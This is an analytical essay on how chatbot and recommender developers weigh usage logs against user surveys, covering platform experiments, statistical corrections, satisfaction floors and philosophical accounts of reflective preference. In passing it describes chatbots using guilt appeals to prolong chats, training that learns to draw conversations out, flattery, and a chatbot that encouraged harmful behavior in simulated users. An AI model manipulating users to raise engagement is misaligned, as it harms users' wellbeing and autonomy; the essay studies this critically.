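Several companies have run tests with real users of rankings that use predicted survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules of thumb. A small model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. Most of its inputs already existed, including the main system's predictions of what viewers would do.

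A second team at Meta asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-day test of a ranking that used predicted answers to this question.

| Test | Survey question | Change in survey answers | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (Kuaishou, two parts of the app) | Are you satisfied with this video? | Satisfied: +0.9% and +0.5% | Watch time: +0.6% and +0.5% |
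| Meta (over 10 million users) | Does it match your interests? | High ratings: +5.4%; low ratings: −6.8% | Total engagement: +5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues (Meta) | Will you return for more like this? | Not reported | Sessions per user: +0.03%; skipped videos: −0.19% |
| Yu and colleagues (TikTok, after launch) | Is this video suitable for TikTok? | "Inappropriate": −2.1% | Reports: −1.8%; dislikes: −2.6% |

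Usage and stated satisfaction improved together where the companies measured both. But companies have little reason to launch or publicize a change that pleases users while reducing usage, so published tests can't show how often the two conflict. Most of these tests also lasted only a week or two.

Some tests don't measure stated satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for correcting bias in satisfaction labels, tested for seven days on a short-video platform, partly on top of Kuaishou's system. Every measure improved, but the paper's "user satisfaction metrics" were retention, viewing time, likes, follows, forwards and comments. The test shows that people used the app more, but not whether they were more satisfied with it.

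Bakhshi's team also compared three survey questions. Adding viewers' answers about whether they would return raised the model's accuracy in predicting next-day returns from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video had been worth their time or matched their interests did not improve accuracy significantly. The comparison covers only one day, and the model already had extensive data on each person's past behavior. Still, a company that picks survey questions by how well they predict return visits would drop "worth your time," the question closest to a reflective judgment. At Facebook, using predicted answers to that question to rank political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020, according to a document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

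### Correcting predictions with a small survey

A predictor that is often wrong about individual chats can still help to compare two versions of a chatbot, provided that someone measures its average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method. It takes the average prediction for all chats and subtracts the average amount by which the predictions were too high in the surveyed chats:

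corrected satisfaction = average prediction, all chats − (average prediction − average answer, surveyed chats)

Suppose a company compares versions A and B of its chatbot. It has 100,000 chats with each version and has surveyed the users in 1,000 of them.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, all chats | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Average prediction, surveyed chats | 0.71 | 0.65 |
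| Average answer, surveyed chats | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Correction | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Corrected satisfaction | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The predictions alone put A ahead by four points, but after the correction B leads by eight. This could happen if A ended its replies with teasers and the predictor had learned from an older version that people who keep chatting are happy.

To see whether the reversal could be due to chance, the company needs the spread of the prediction errors. If their standard deviation is 0.4, the standard error of each correction is

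0.4/√1,000 ≈ 0.013

The average over all 100,000 chats adds almost nothing to this error. The standard error of the difference between the versions is about 0.018 (0.013 × √2). B's lead of 0.08 is more than four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

The survey answers alone, 0.61 and 0.67, already put B ahead. The predictions add precision. If users answer only yes or no, the survey alone has a standard error of about 0.015, and the company would need nearly 1,500 answers per version to get it down to 0.013. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: the number of answers needed falls by roughly the share of the variation that the predictor explains. In this example, that is about a third. For the platform whose predictions had a correlation of 0.2, it would be only 4%, so the platform would still need about 960 answers for every 1,000 it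 would need without predictions.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than the survey alone. To address this, it multiplies every prediction by a number λ before making the correction. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, for any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the predictor is biased.

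The method has two main conditions. First, the predictor must have learned from other data, because it will look too accurate on answers it has already seen. If a company has too few answers to want to set any aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a way to use the same answers for both fitting and correcting. Second, the surveyed chats must resemble the rest. The standard formulas may no longer hold if the company decides what to ask next based on earlier answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts them to this case for ranking language models.

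The correction applies to an average, so it has limited use in training. Subtracting 0.10 from the score of every reply by version A doesn't change how those replies rank against each other, so reinforcement learning would continue as before. A company can use the corrected average to decide against releasing version A, but the correction would not have prevented training from producing it.

### People who don't answer

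Surveyed chats rarely resemble the rest, because people choose whether to answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 400 are not. If 20% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones answer, the company gets 120 favorable answers and 40 unfavorable ones. It concludes that 75% of its users are satisfied, when only 60% are.

If the company knew the response rates, it could fix this by dividing each group of answers by its rate:

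120/0.20 = 600 satisfied; 40/0.10 = 400 dissatisfied

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Each satisfied respondent stands for five users and each dissatisfied one for ten.

But the company can't work out the two rates from its survey. It knows that 160 of 1,000 people answered, and it doesn't know how many of the other 840 were satisfied. The same 160 answers are consistent with very different situations:

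| Response rate, satisfied users | Response rate, dissatisfied users | Users actually satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 16% | 16% | 75% |
| 15% | 20% | 80% |

Companies therefore estimate response rates from information they have about all users. TikTok trained a second model to predict whether a viewer who sees a survey will answer it, using demographic information, the video's popularity and how many surveys the viewer has answered before. Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region, activity and time on the platform. Weighting survey answers by these estimates helps if, for example, new users are both less satisfied and less likely to answer. It doesn't correct for dissatisfied new users answering less often than satisfied new users, because both groups get the same weight.

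Among the quarter of TikTok users least likely to answer, weighting made the model better at identifying videos that viewers disliked. Given one video a viewer disliked and one they didn't, the model picked out the disliked one 86% of the time with weighting and 71% without it. But TikTok could test this only on users who had answered, and they may differ from the others in that quarter. The company would learn more by paying a random sample of nonrespondents to reply.

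The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou's question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it. The second Meta team showed its survey whether the viewer had watched or skipped the video.

Prediction-powered correction does not solve any of these problems. In the earlier example, version A's average answer of 0.61 came from 1,000 surveyed chats. If dissatisfied users had been less likely to answer, both that average and the corrected estimate of 0.60 would be too high, and the estimate's small standard error would make it look more trustworthy than it was.

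### A floor on satisfaction

Instead of trading satisfaction for use at a fixed rate, a company can maximize use while keeping satisfaction above a minimum, c:

maximize average b, subject to average s ≥ c

| Version | Minutes per day | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 78% |
| Q | 15 | 71% |
| R | 20 | 58% |

With a floor of 70%, the company would choose Q. It only needs to decide the satisfaction level below which no amount of extra use is acceptable, not how many minutes of use a satisfied user is worth.

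During training, developers can enforce the floor by adding a penalty for falling below it. The system maximizes b + μ(s − c), and developers raise μ when satisfaction is too low and reduce it when satisfaction is well above the floor. This is still a weighted sum, with w = 1/(1 + μ), but the floor now determines the weight. Developers therefore make the value choice by setting c rather than w, which is an improvement because managers or regulators can argue about whether 70% of users should be satisfied, while few people could say what a weight of 0.6 means for users.

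Maximizing use subject to a floor on satisfaction tends to push satisfaction down to the floor, where measurement error matters most. With a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, an estimate of 71% for version Q could reflect a true figure of 69%. To be about 95% confident of meeting the floor, the company would have to require an estimate of roughly 72%, which Q would not meet.

Average satisfaction can also hide a badly treated minority. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which encouraged harmful behavior in 2% of simulated users, would meet almost any minimum for average satisfaction. Separate minimums for vulnerable groups would help, but only if the company knows who belongs to those groups and gets enough answers from them.

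The ranking that Bakhshi's team tested adjusts each video's score based on the predicted chance that a viewer would say they'd return. If that chance is above 76%, the video gets a fixed bonus. If it is below 38%, the video gets a penalty that grows with the shortfall. In between, the score stays the same, which avoids acting on predictions that could go either way, though the team set the lower threshold to be right only about 60% of the time. The penalty is something close to a floor, but a video with a high enough engagement score can still outrank others despite it. OpenAI's commitment to block releases over personality problems, even when the live test looks good, is closer to a true floor.

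### Treating both as measures of an unseen value

A more ambitious approach assumes that each reply has some real value to the user, v, which nobody can observe. The log and the survey both measure it with error. If the errors are random and independent, the best estimate weights each measure by its precision, which is one divided by its squared standard error:

v = (b/σ_b² + s/σ_s²) / (1/σ_b² + 1/σ_s²)

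Suppose the log gives an estimate of 0.80 for a chatbot's value, with a standard error of 0.02, and a small survey gives 0.50, with a standard error of 0.10. The precisions are 2,500 and 100, so the log gets 96% of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.79.

That is reasonable if the log's error is random. But if the log counts stuck users as absorbed ones, its estimate will be too high every time. The true value could be 0.50, and the formula would have given almost no weight to the measure that was right. Collecting more log data makes this worse, because the log's standard error shrinks and its weight grows while the bias stays the same.

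Developers can allow for systematic error if they know its typical size. If the log is often off by 0.3, its squared error is 0.02² + 0.3² ≈ 0.09, so its weight drops to 10% and the combined estimate drops to 0.53. But developers can measure the log's systematic error only by comparing the log with judgments they trust more, so they still need the survey.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried a version of this idea on Twitter's notifications, using three days of data from millions of users. They treated whether a user valued a tweet as an unseen yes-or-no fact, and each action as evidence about it. To connect actions to value, they needed an "anchor", an action whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. They also drew a diagram of which actions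 depend on which, since a user has to open a notification before replying to it. With the anchor, the diagram and some further assumptions, they could calculate the probability that a user valued a tweet from the user's actions.

The diagram mattered a great deal. Each figure in the table is the probability that the user valued the tweet, given a starting probability of 0.5.

| Action | All actions assumed independent | Opening and "See less often" assumed unconnected | Full model |
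|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

When the researchers treated the actions as independent, most of the calculated probabilities came out negative, which is impossible, so they set the negative values to zero. The next model implied that clicking on a tweet is a sign of not valuing it, because people often open a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often." The figures looked sensible once the diagram included this connection. The full model could also account for combinations of actions. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.91), but weaker evidence if the user was already in the app and clicked it (0.64).

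The main evidence for the model, however, is that its results look sensible. Milli and colleagues recommend comparing them with users' survey answers but did not report doing so. They also had to assume that randomly sent notifications had no value and that half of those chosen by the algorithm had value, assumptions they describe as suitable only for a rough estimate. The anchor can also leave systematic errors in place. Someone who stares at an infuriating tweet for 15 seconds and writes an angry reply may never press "See less often," and the model would count the viewing time and the reply as strong evidence of value. It could make the same error with a chatbot's guilt appeals if users resented them but didn't press a button to say so.

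### Why the predictor goes out of date

Training changes the relation between traces and satisfaction, so a predictor fitted to the old chatbot may be wrong about the new one. Suppose that 90% of the old version's long chats came from absorbed users, of whom 85% were satisfied, and 10% came from stuck users, of whom 35% were. Overall, 80% of users in long chats were satisfied:

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

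A predictor fitted to these chats learns that a long chat means an 80% chance of satisfaction. The company then trains the chatbot to raise predicted satisfaction, and the chatbot learns to draw chats out. Now only 40% of long chats come from absorbed users, and the true figure is 55%:

0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55

The predictor still gives 80%. Absorbed and stuck users are each as satisfied as before, but their proportions have changed. The old survey answers don't reflect this change, so detecting it requires new answers about the new version.

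Random errors are also a problem. If four replies are equally good, the one with the highest predicted satisfaction is the one the predictor overrates most. Repeated training on these scores therefore accumulates the predictor's errors, even if they were small and averaged out to zero at first.

Traces on the platforms have also changed their meaning for more ordinary reasons. After Twitter began to play videos automatically, for example, "watching" one presumably revealed less than before. Milli's team suggest re-estimating their model regularly, which works as long as the anchor keeps its meaning. Li and colleagues found that a fixed reference model didn't suit a system that learns continuously, so they update the part that learns from survey answers along with the rest.

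A company can test whether its predictor still works before relying on it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, do this for cheap scores from AI judges, but the same check would work for predictions from logs. For each new version of a system, they collect a small sample of judgments from a more trusted source and test whether the adjusted scores are still right on average. In their experiment with five versions and 4,961 prompts, trusted judgments for 5% of the data were enough to put pairs of versions in the right order 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. One version, which was deliberately adversarial, failed the check, and in such cases the method gives no estimate of how good the version is.

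If the check fails, the developers need to refit the predictor on answers about the new version, keeping some back for the next correction. Live tests are not a complete substitute. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that a new version usually gets a small share of users and learns from data that mostly reflect the old version. Such tests often underestimate the new version, so a company may keep a worse system because the data suit it better.

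Refitting a predictor of user judgments takes time because new judgments have to be collected, and the best ones take the longest. At Kuaishou's rates, collecting 1,000 survey answers requires more than 10 million video views. Answers that users give after learning how the advice turned out may take weeks. Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours, but a predictor of these later judgments couldn't be refitted that often. Developers have to train less often or rely on quicker answers from people who know less about the outcome.

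## Deciding which signal should prevail when they conflict

Before collecting better judgments, a company should decide what it will do if they contradict the usage log. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.8 on use and 0.4 on satisfaction. The right response depends on why the scores differ, which their average of 0.6 does not show. If the survey was measuring annoyance about the price, the 0.4 is weak evidence about the quality of the replies. If users are drawn to a chatbot that they wish they used less, both scores are accurate, and collecting more data will not make them agree.

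Averaging therefore confuses the question of which signal is more accurate with the question of which has more authority over what the system should do. Evidence alone can answer only the first question.

Zimring and Rosenheck describe a laboratory that the drug company Ciba-Geigy commissioned in Tarrytown, New York. The designers and the contractor staked their profits, $300,000 and $1.2 million respectively, on the project's schedule, cost and user satisfaction. A third of the money depended on satisfaction. The laboratory's users answered 14 questions with "acceptable" or "not acceptable," and the building needed 70% satisfaction to pass. Where it fell short, the parties could substitute physical measurements for the users' answers. That rule favored the designers and the contractor, because measurements could overturn users' disapproval but not their approval. Still, the scientists who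 would work there had helped to set the criteria, and everyone knew the rule before the results came in.

### Checking which signal is accurate

People who evaluate buildings often check one source of evidence against another. San Francisco's new central library opened in 1996 amid controversy, partly because it had moved books into closed stacks to make room for computers. Evaluators interviewed staff and users, watched people use the building, and analyzed its records. They found that people had trouble finding their way around and getting to the books. A count of requests from the closed stacks would not have included any of the books readers might have picked up while browsing.

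AI developers can make similar checks in a fixed order, starting with the ones that need no new data.

1. Was the choice free and informed? If not, the log shows what users did but not what they prefer.
2. Was the action a remedy? If people did something because the product had failed them, more of it counts against the product.
3. Did the survey ask about the thing itself? A rating of the whole app can't settle whether one reply was good. The manager of the US Postal Service's building evaluations found written comments more useful than satisfaction scores for revising design guidelines, because the comments were more specific.
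4. When did the person answer? An early answer can't reflect consequences that have not happened yet, and a late one relies on memory. Showing people the old conversation before asking about it would help.
5. Would a small experiment separate the explanations that remain? A developer can remove a feature for some randomly chosen users, or add a point at which they have to decide whether to go on.

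Building owners run such trials too. The US General Services Administration used one floor of its headquarters to test office designs, and frequently surveyed and observed the staff there. A software developer can assign people at random, which is hard to do with buildings. The developer should also write down beforehand what each result would mean, or it may explain away an unwelcome one.

### A companion chatbot that users regret

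Suppose people chat with an artificial companion for two hours a night and rate its replies highly, but a month later many say they wish they had spent less time on it. They could have left at any point, but if the app responds to goodbyes by trying to make them feel guilty, the company should discount the minutes that follow. People may also chat for hours to relieve loneliness, in which case the minutes partly measure how lonely they are.

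The ratings and the regret may not conflict, because users rate each reply separately but regret spending whole evenings on them. A user can truthfully say that every reply was charming and that 200 of them were too many. The regret has the advantage of coming after the lost sleep, but it may also reflect embarrassment about having an artificial friend.

To find out, the company could show a random half of its users a message after 45 minutes that asks whether they want to continue and offers two equally prominent buttons. The next day, it would ask all users whether they regretted the time they had spent.

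| Effect on sessions | Effect on regret | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter | Falls | Many people were staying longer than they wanted |
| Much shorter | No change | People regret something else, such as what they told the chatbot |
| Little change | No change | People want to chat this long, or they dismiss the message unread |
| Little change | Falls | People mind the time less when they have decided to spend it |

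The company should compare everyone assigned to see the message with everyone else. Comparing people who stopped with people who carried on would be misleading, because they probably differ in other ways.

ChatGPT already has a similar feature. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a 2025 OpenAI post, shows a reminder that suggests a break after a long chat and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." The reminder may well get people to stop, but the clicks would be poor evidence, since neither button fits a user who wants to leave because the chat was useless.

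If sessions and regret both fall, users were right to regret the time they spent, and the company should stop rewarding the chatbot for minutes of use. It can still use the ratings to judge the chatbot's tone.

### Code that programmers accept and then rewrite

Suppose programmers accept most of a coding assistant's suggestions but rewrite much of that code within the hour. Because they can refuse a suggestion, accepting it may indicate that they found it useful, though some may accept it just to read it properly. They could be rewriting the code because it was bad or because it was a useful draft that needed ordinary work. If a programmer spends four minutes rewriting a suggestion, the log looks the same whether writing the code from scratch would have taken six minutes, so that the suggestion saved two, or three minutes, so that it added one.

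The company would learn more by asking programmers why they changed the assistant's code, right after they changed it, than by asking whether they like the assistant. Programmers know whether the code was wrong or just not to their taste, but they are much less reliable about how much time the assistant saved them, as METR's 2025 trial showed.

An experiment is therefore worth running. The company could randomly assign tasks to two versions of the assistant and measure how long the code takes to pass review and how many faults turn up later. When judging time, the company should trust the result over both the acceptance rate and the programmers' estimates. Comparing two versions also avoids a problem METR ran into later, when many developers refused to work without AI.

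People could still disagree about an AI assistant even if its effects were measured perfectly. If it makes programmers slightly slower but less tired, a programmer might reasonably want to keep it while an employer might reasonably object.

### An answer service with short visits

Suppose people visit an answer service for 40 seconds and say they are satisfied. These signals appear to conflict if we assume longer visits are better, but OpenAI says that less time in its product is often a sign that it worked. Users' next actions can show whether the short visit was a success. If they immediately search elsewhere, they may have given up, but if they instead return another day with a different question, their behavior is consistent with what they said.

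But both signals can look good when the answer is wrong. Someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps, and gets a confident but mistaken answer, will leave quickly and satisfied. Asking them about the answer again later helps only if they have discovered the mistake by then. The company therefore needs experts to check a random sample of answers, and it should give their findings more weight than users' satisfaction when judging whether an answer was correct. It could also tell users about the mistakes and ask for a second rating, which would show how much of their satisfaction had depended on believing the answer.

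### The case for reflective judgment

Now suppose the companion chatbot's users pass every check. They know what they give up by chatting and are free to stop, but they still spend two hours a night on it and wish they didn't. Their behavior and their stated wishes have both been read correctly, so we have to decide which should guide the chatbot.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. For Frankfurt, the addict identifies with the second desire, and the craving is more like an outside force. On this view, a company that trains its chatbot to maximize the time users spend with it is serving a desire that the user rejects.

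Informed-preference theories give a different reason for reflective judgment's authority. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind. Reflective judgment has authority because it is closer to that ideal. The two views can conflict when someone wants to be rid of a harmless pleasure because they falsely believe it damages the brain. Frankfurt's account seems to favor the wish to stop, while Harsanyi's does not, because the wish rests on a mistake.

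Both have well-known difficulties. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire and needs some further source of authority. The problem with Harsanyi's ideal is more practical, since nobody has all the relevant facts. A developer can only guess what a fully informed user would want, and a predictive model's guess can also be wrong.

People's reflections may also describe who they would like to be, or who they think others want them to be. A man who says in a survey that he wants fewer football clips and more lectures may just be embarrassed about the football. If the app gives him lectures, he will probably close it. A developer could check whether he still prefers lectures when the answer is anonymous, when he sees which clips he would lose, and after he has tried them for a week. If the preference disappears under these conditions, it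 should not override what he watches.

### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with people's choices for their own good. If the companion company limited everyone to an hour a night because a survey had found regret, it would be paternalistic and would also restrict the people who regretted nothing. If the company instead stopped rewarding guilt appeals in training, users could still chat all night. The objection that a measure is paternalistic is therefore much stronger against limits and refusals than against a change in the training reward. The company also has to reward something, and rewarding minutes of use is no more neutral than rewarding satisfaction.

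A more serious worry is that a company could use "what users would want on reflection" to justify almost anything, including a more expensive subscription, and users can't easily check the claim. That is a good reason to require answers from actual users wherever possible.

### A criterion based on choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare without deciding which of their desires is the real one. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they describe each choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions," such as the time of day or which option comes first. These conditions can affect what someone picks but do not change what the options are worth. Their criterion is roughly this:

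x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any of the conditions observed.

Applied to the companion chatbot, the options are to carry on or to stop.

| | After a guilt appeal | After a neutral question | When setting a limit that morning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | Carries on | Carries on | Chooses no limit | Carrying on is better |
| User B | Carries on | Stops | Chooses to stop | No ranking |
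| User C | Stops | Stops | Chooses to stop | Stopping is better |

The criterion does not rank the options for user B, whose choices contradict each other. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside a choice if evidence shows that the person misunderstood the situation. Their example is the American visitor to Britain who looks left and unintentionally steps in front of a car coming from the right. If user B stayed because they believed that the chatbot would suffer, the analyst can ignore that choice, and the criterion then ranks stopping above staying.

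If user B was just tempted, it is much less clear that they made a mistake. The criterion then leaves the case undecided, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help a developer who has to train the chatbot to do something. Someone must also decide which choices to ignore, which raises again the question of authority that the criterion was meant to avoid.

### Choice and predicted happiness

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, tested whether people would choose the option they expected to make them happier. Respondents considered pairs of options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep and one that pays $140,000 and allows six. They said which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The two answers usually matched, but they differed in systematic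 ways. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being.

These choices were hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of statement. A 2014 study by the same economists used real decisions. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training programs, which largely determine where they will work. The trade-offs implied by the students' rankings, for example between prestige and other features, differed substantially from those implied by their expected well-being.

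If people knowingly give up some happiness for something else they value, a happiness score shouldn't automatically override their choices. A survey meant to override behavior should therefore measure whether people think something was worth it, all things considered. But these results give little support for relying on a chatbot's usage log, because people don't deliberate about sending one more message the way a medical student deliberates for months about a career.

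### Letting users set the rule

A company could also let each user decide which signal the chatbot should follow. At a calm moment, a user could tell it to suggest a break after an hour, or to go by their weekly review and ignore their clicks. This allows for differences between people, and it turns what they decide on reflection into an instruction the chatbot can follow.

Most people will probably never open the settings, so the developer still has to choose a default. The setting may also reflect what users hope to do rather than what they will do, and a user who sets a limit at noon can remove it at one in the morning. One compromise is to let users tighten a limit immediately but make them wait until the next day to loosen it, so that the earlier choice holds overnight.

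OpenAI has a rule of this kind in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version lets the model depart from some defaults based on context or a user's history, but from others only if someone explicitly asks (OpenAI, 2025). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, a post from March 2026, gives tone and style as examples of the first group, and truthfulness and objectivity as examples of the second, which it says "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes." So if a user hearts every flattering reply, the chatbot may become warmer but should not become less honest.

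This division of authority is sensible because misreading a trace does little damage when only the tone depends on it. However, the rule covers only how a trained model treats one user, so it does not determine what the model learns from everyone's hearts.

### Where neither signal is enough

Some effects fall on people whose behavior isn't recorded and who aren't surveyed. Goins and Moezzi describe building operators so anxious to avoid complaints that they run the heating or cooling long before people arrive or after they leave. The occupants may all be comfortable, and their complaints and satisfaction scores won't reflect the wasted energy. A chatbot that helps someone win an argument unfairly may please its user at the other person's expense. Changing how the user's signals are weighted can't reveal these harms, so a developer has to ask the people affected or set limits that user approval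 can't override.

Effects that users can't see also need another source of evidence, such as security tests for code and expert checks for medical answers. Users are still the authority on what they want, usually safe code or correct advice, but they can't tell whether they got it.

Preferences that the system has shaped are harder to handle. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were more interested in AI companionship after four weeks with a warm chatbot than after four weeks with a cold one. If such people later say they are glad to have an artificial friend, the chatbot has helped to produce that approval. They might have disagreed beforehand, and it isn't obvious which judgment should prevail, since a good music teacher also changes what students like. A fair test might be whether people still approve once they know how the change came about. Comparing them with a randomly assigned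 group without the chatbot would at least show how much it had changed them.

Companies sometimes handle such cases by overruling both signals. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to it, and clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy. Users who want that attachment might call this paternalistic. The training is easier to defend if the chatbot helped create their desire for it.

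### What developers say they do

OpenAI's current Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026, is organized around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), includes a passage on reflective judgment in which OpenAI warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made."

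Under this policy, a predicted judgment can justify raising a question, but the user still decides. That works well for an email but offers less guidance for training, where the reward has to rank replies before any user has reflected on them. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what the model should do in difficult cases.

OpenAI wrote in March that the Spec commits it to optimizing replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." Someone still has to decide which time is beneficial. OpenAI gave a partial answer in its 2025 post, where, The Decoder reports, its "real test" was whether people return to ChatGPT and feel they are making progress. This test combines a behavioral trace, returning, with the user's own judgment of progress. It is better than counting minutes, although people may feel they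 are making progress when they are not.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position with fewer rules. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging, which is that we return to them because they add something to our lives. Whether a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. For engagement, the practical difference looks small, because both companies give considerable weight to what users would think on reflection and neither wants the model to impose its own view of what is good for them.

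There is much less evidence about whether the companies follow these policies. In March, OpenAI released test scenarios that cover as much of the Spec as possible, and it reports that newer models comply more often than older ones. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. It also admits that its models do not fully follow the Spec, partly because training can inadvertently teach them something else. The Spec's October 2026 version repeats the admission, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

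These tests can show whether a model flatters a user or encourages dependence in a given scenario, but not whether OpenAI's training rewarded the time users spend with the model. OpenAI says the commitment on engagement goes beyond directly measurable behavior. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations has a similar gap. It documented a conflict between thumbs-ups and users' interests, but not which prevailed when Anthropic trained its next model.

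New York City's School Construction Authority had a comparable problem when it required architects and engineers to evaluate their own school buildings. According to Zimring and Rosenheck, it reviewed the results before approving them and made some evaluators reschedule interviews when it suspected them of introducing bias. An outside reviewer of an AI company would need similar powers, including access to the rewards used in training, to find out whether the company follows its stated policy on engagement.
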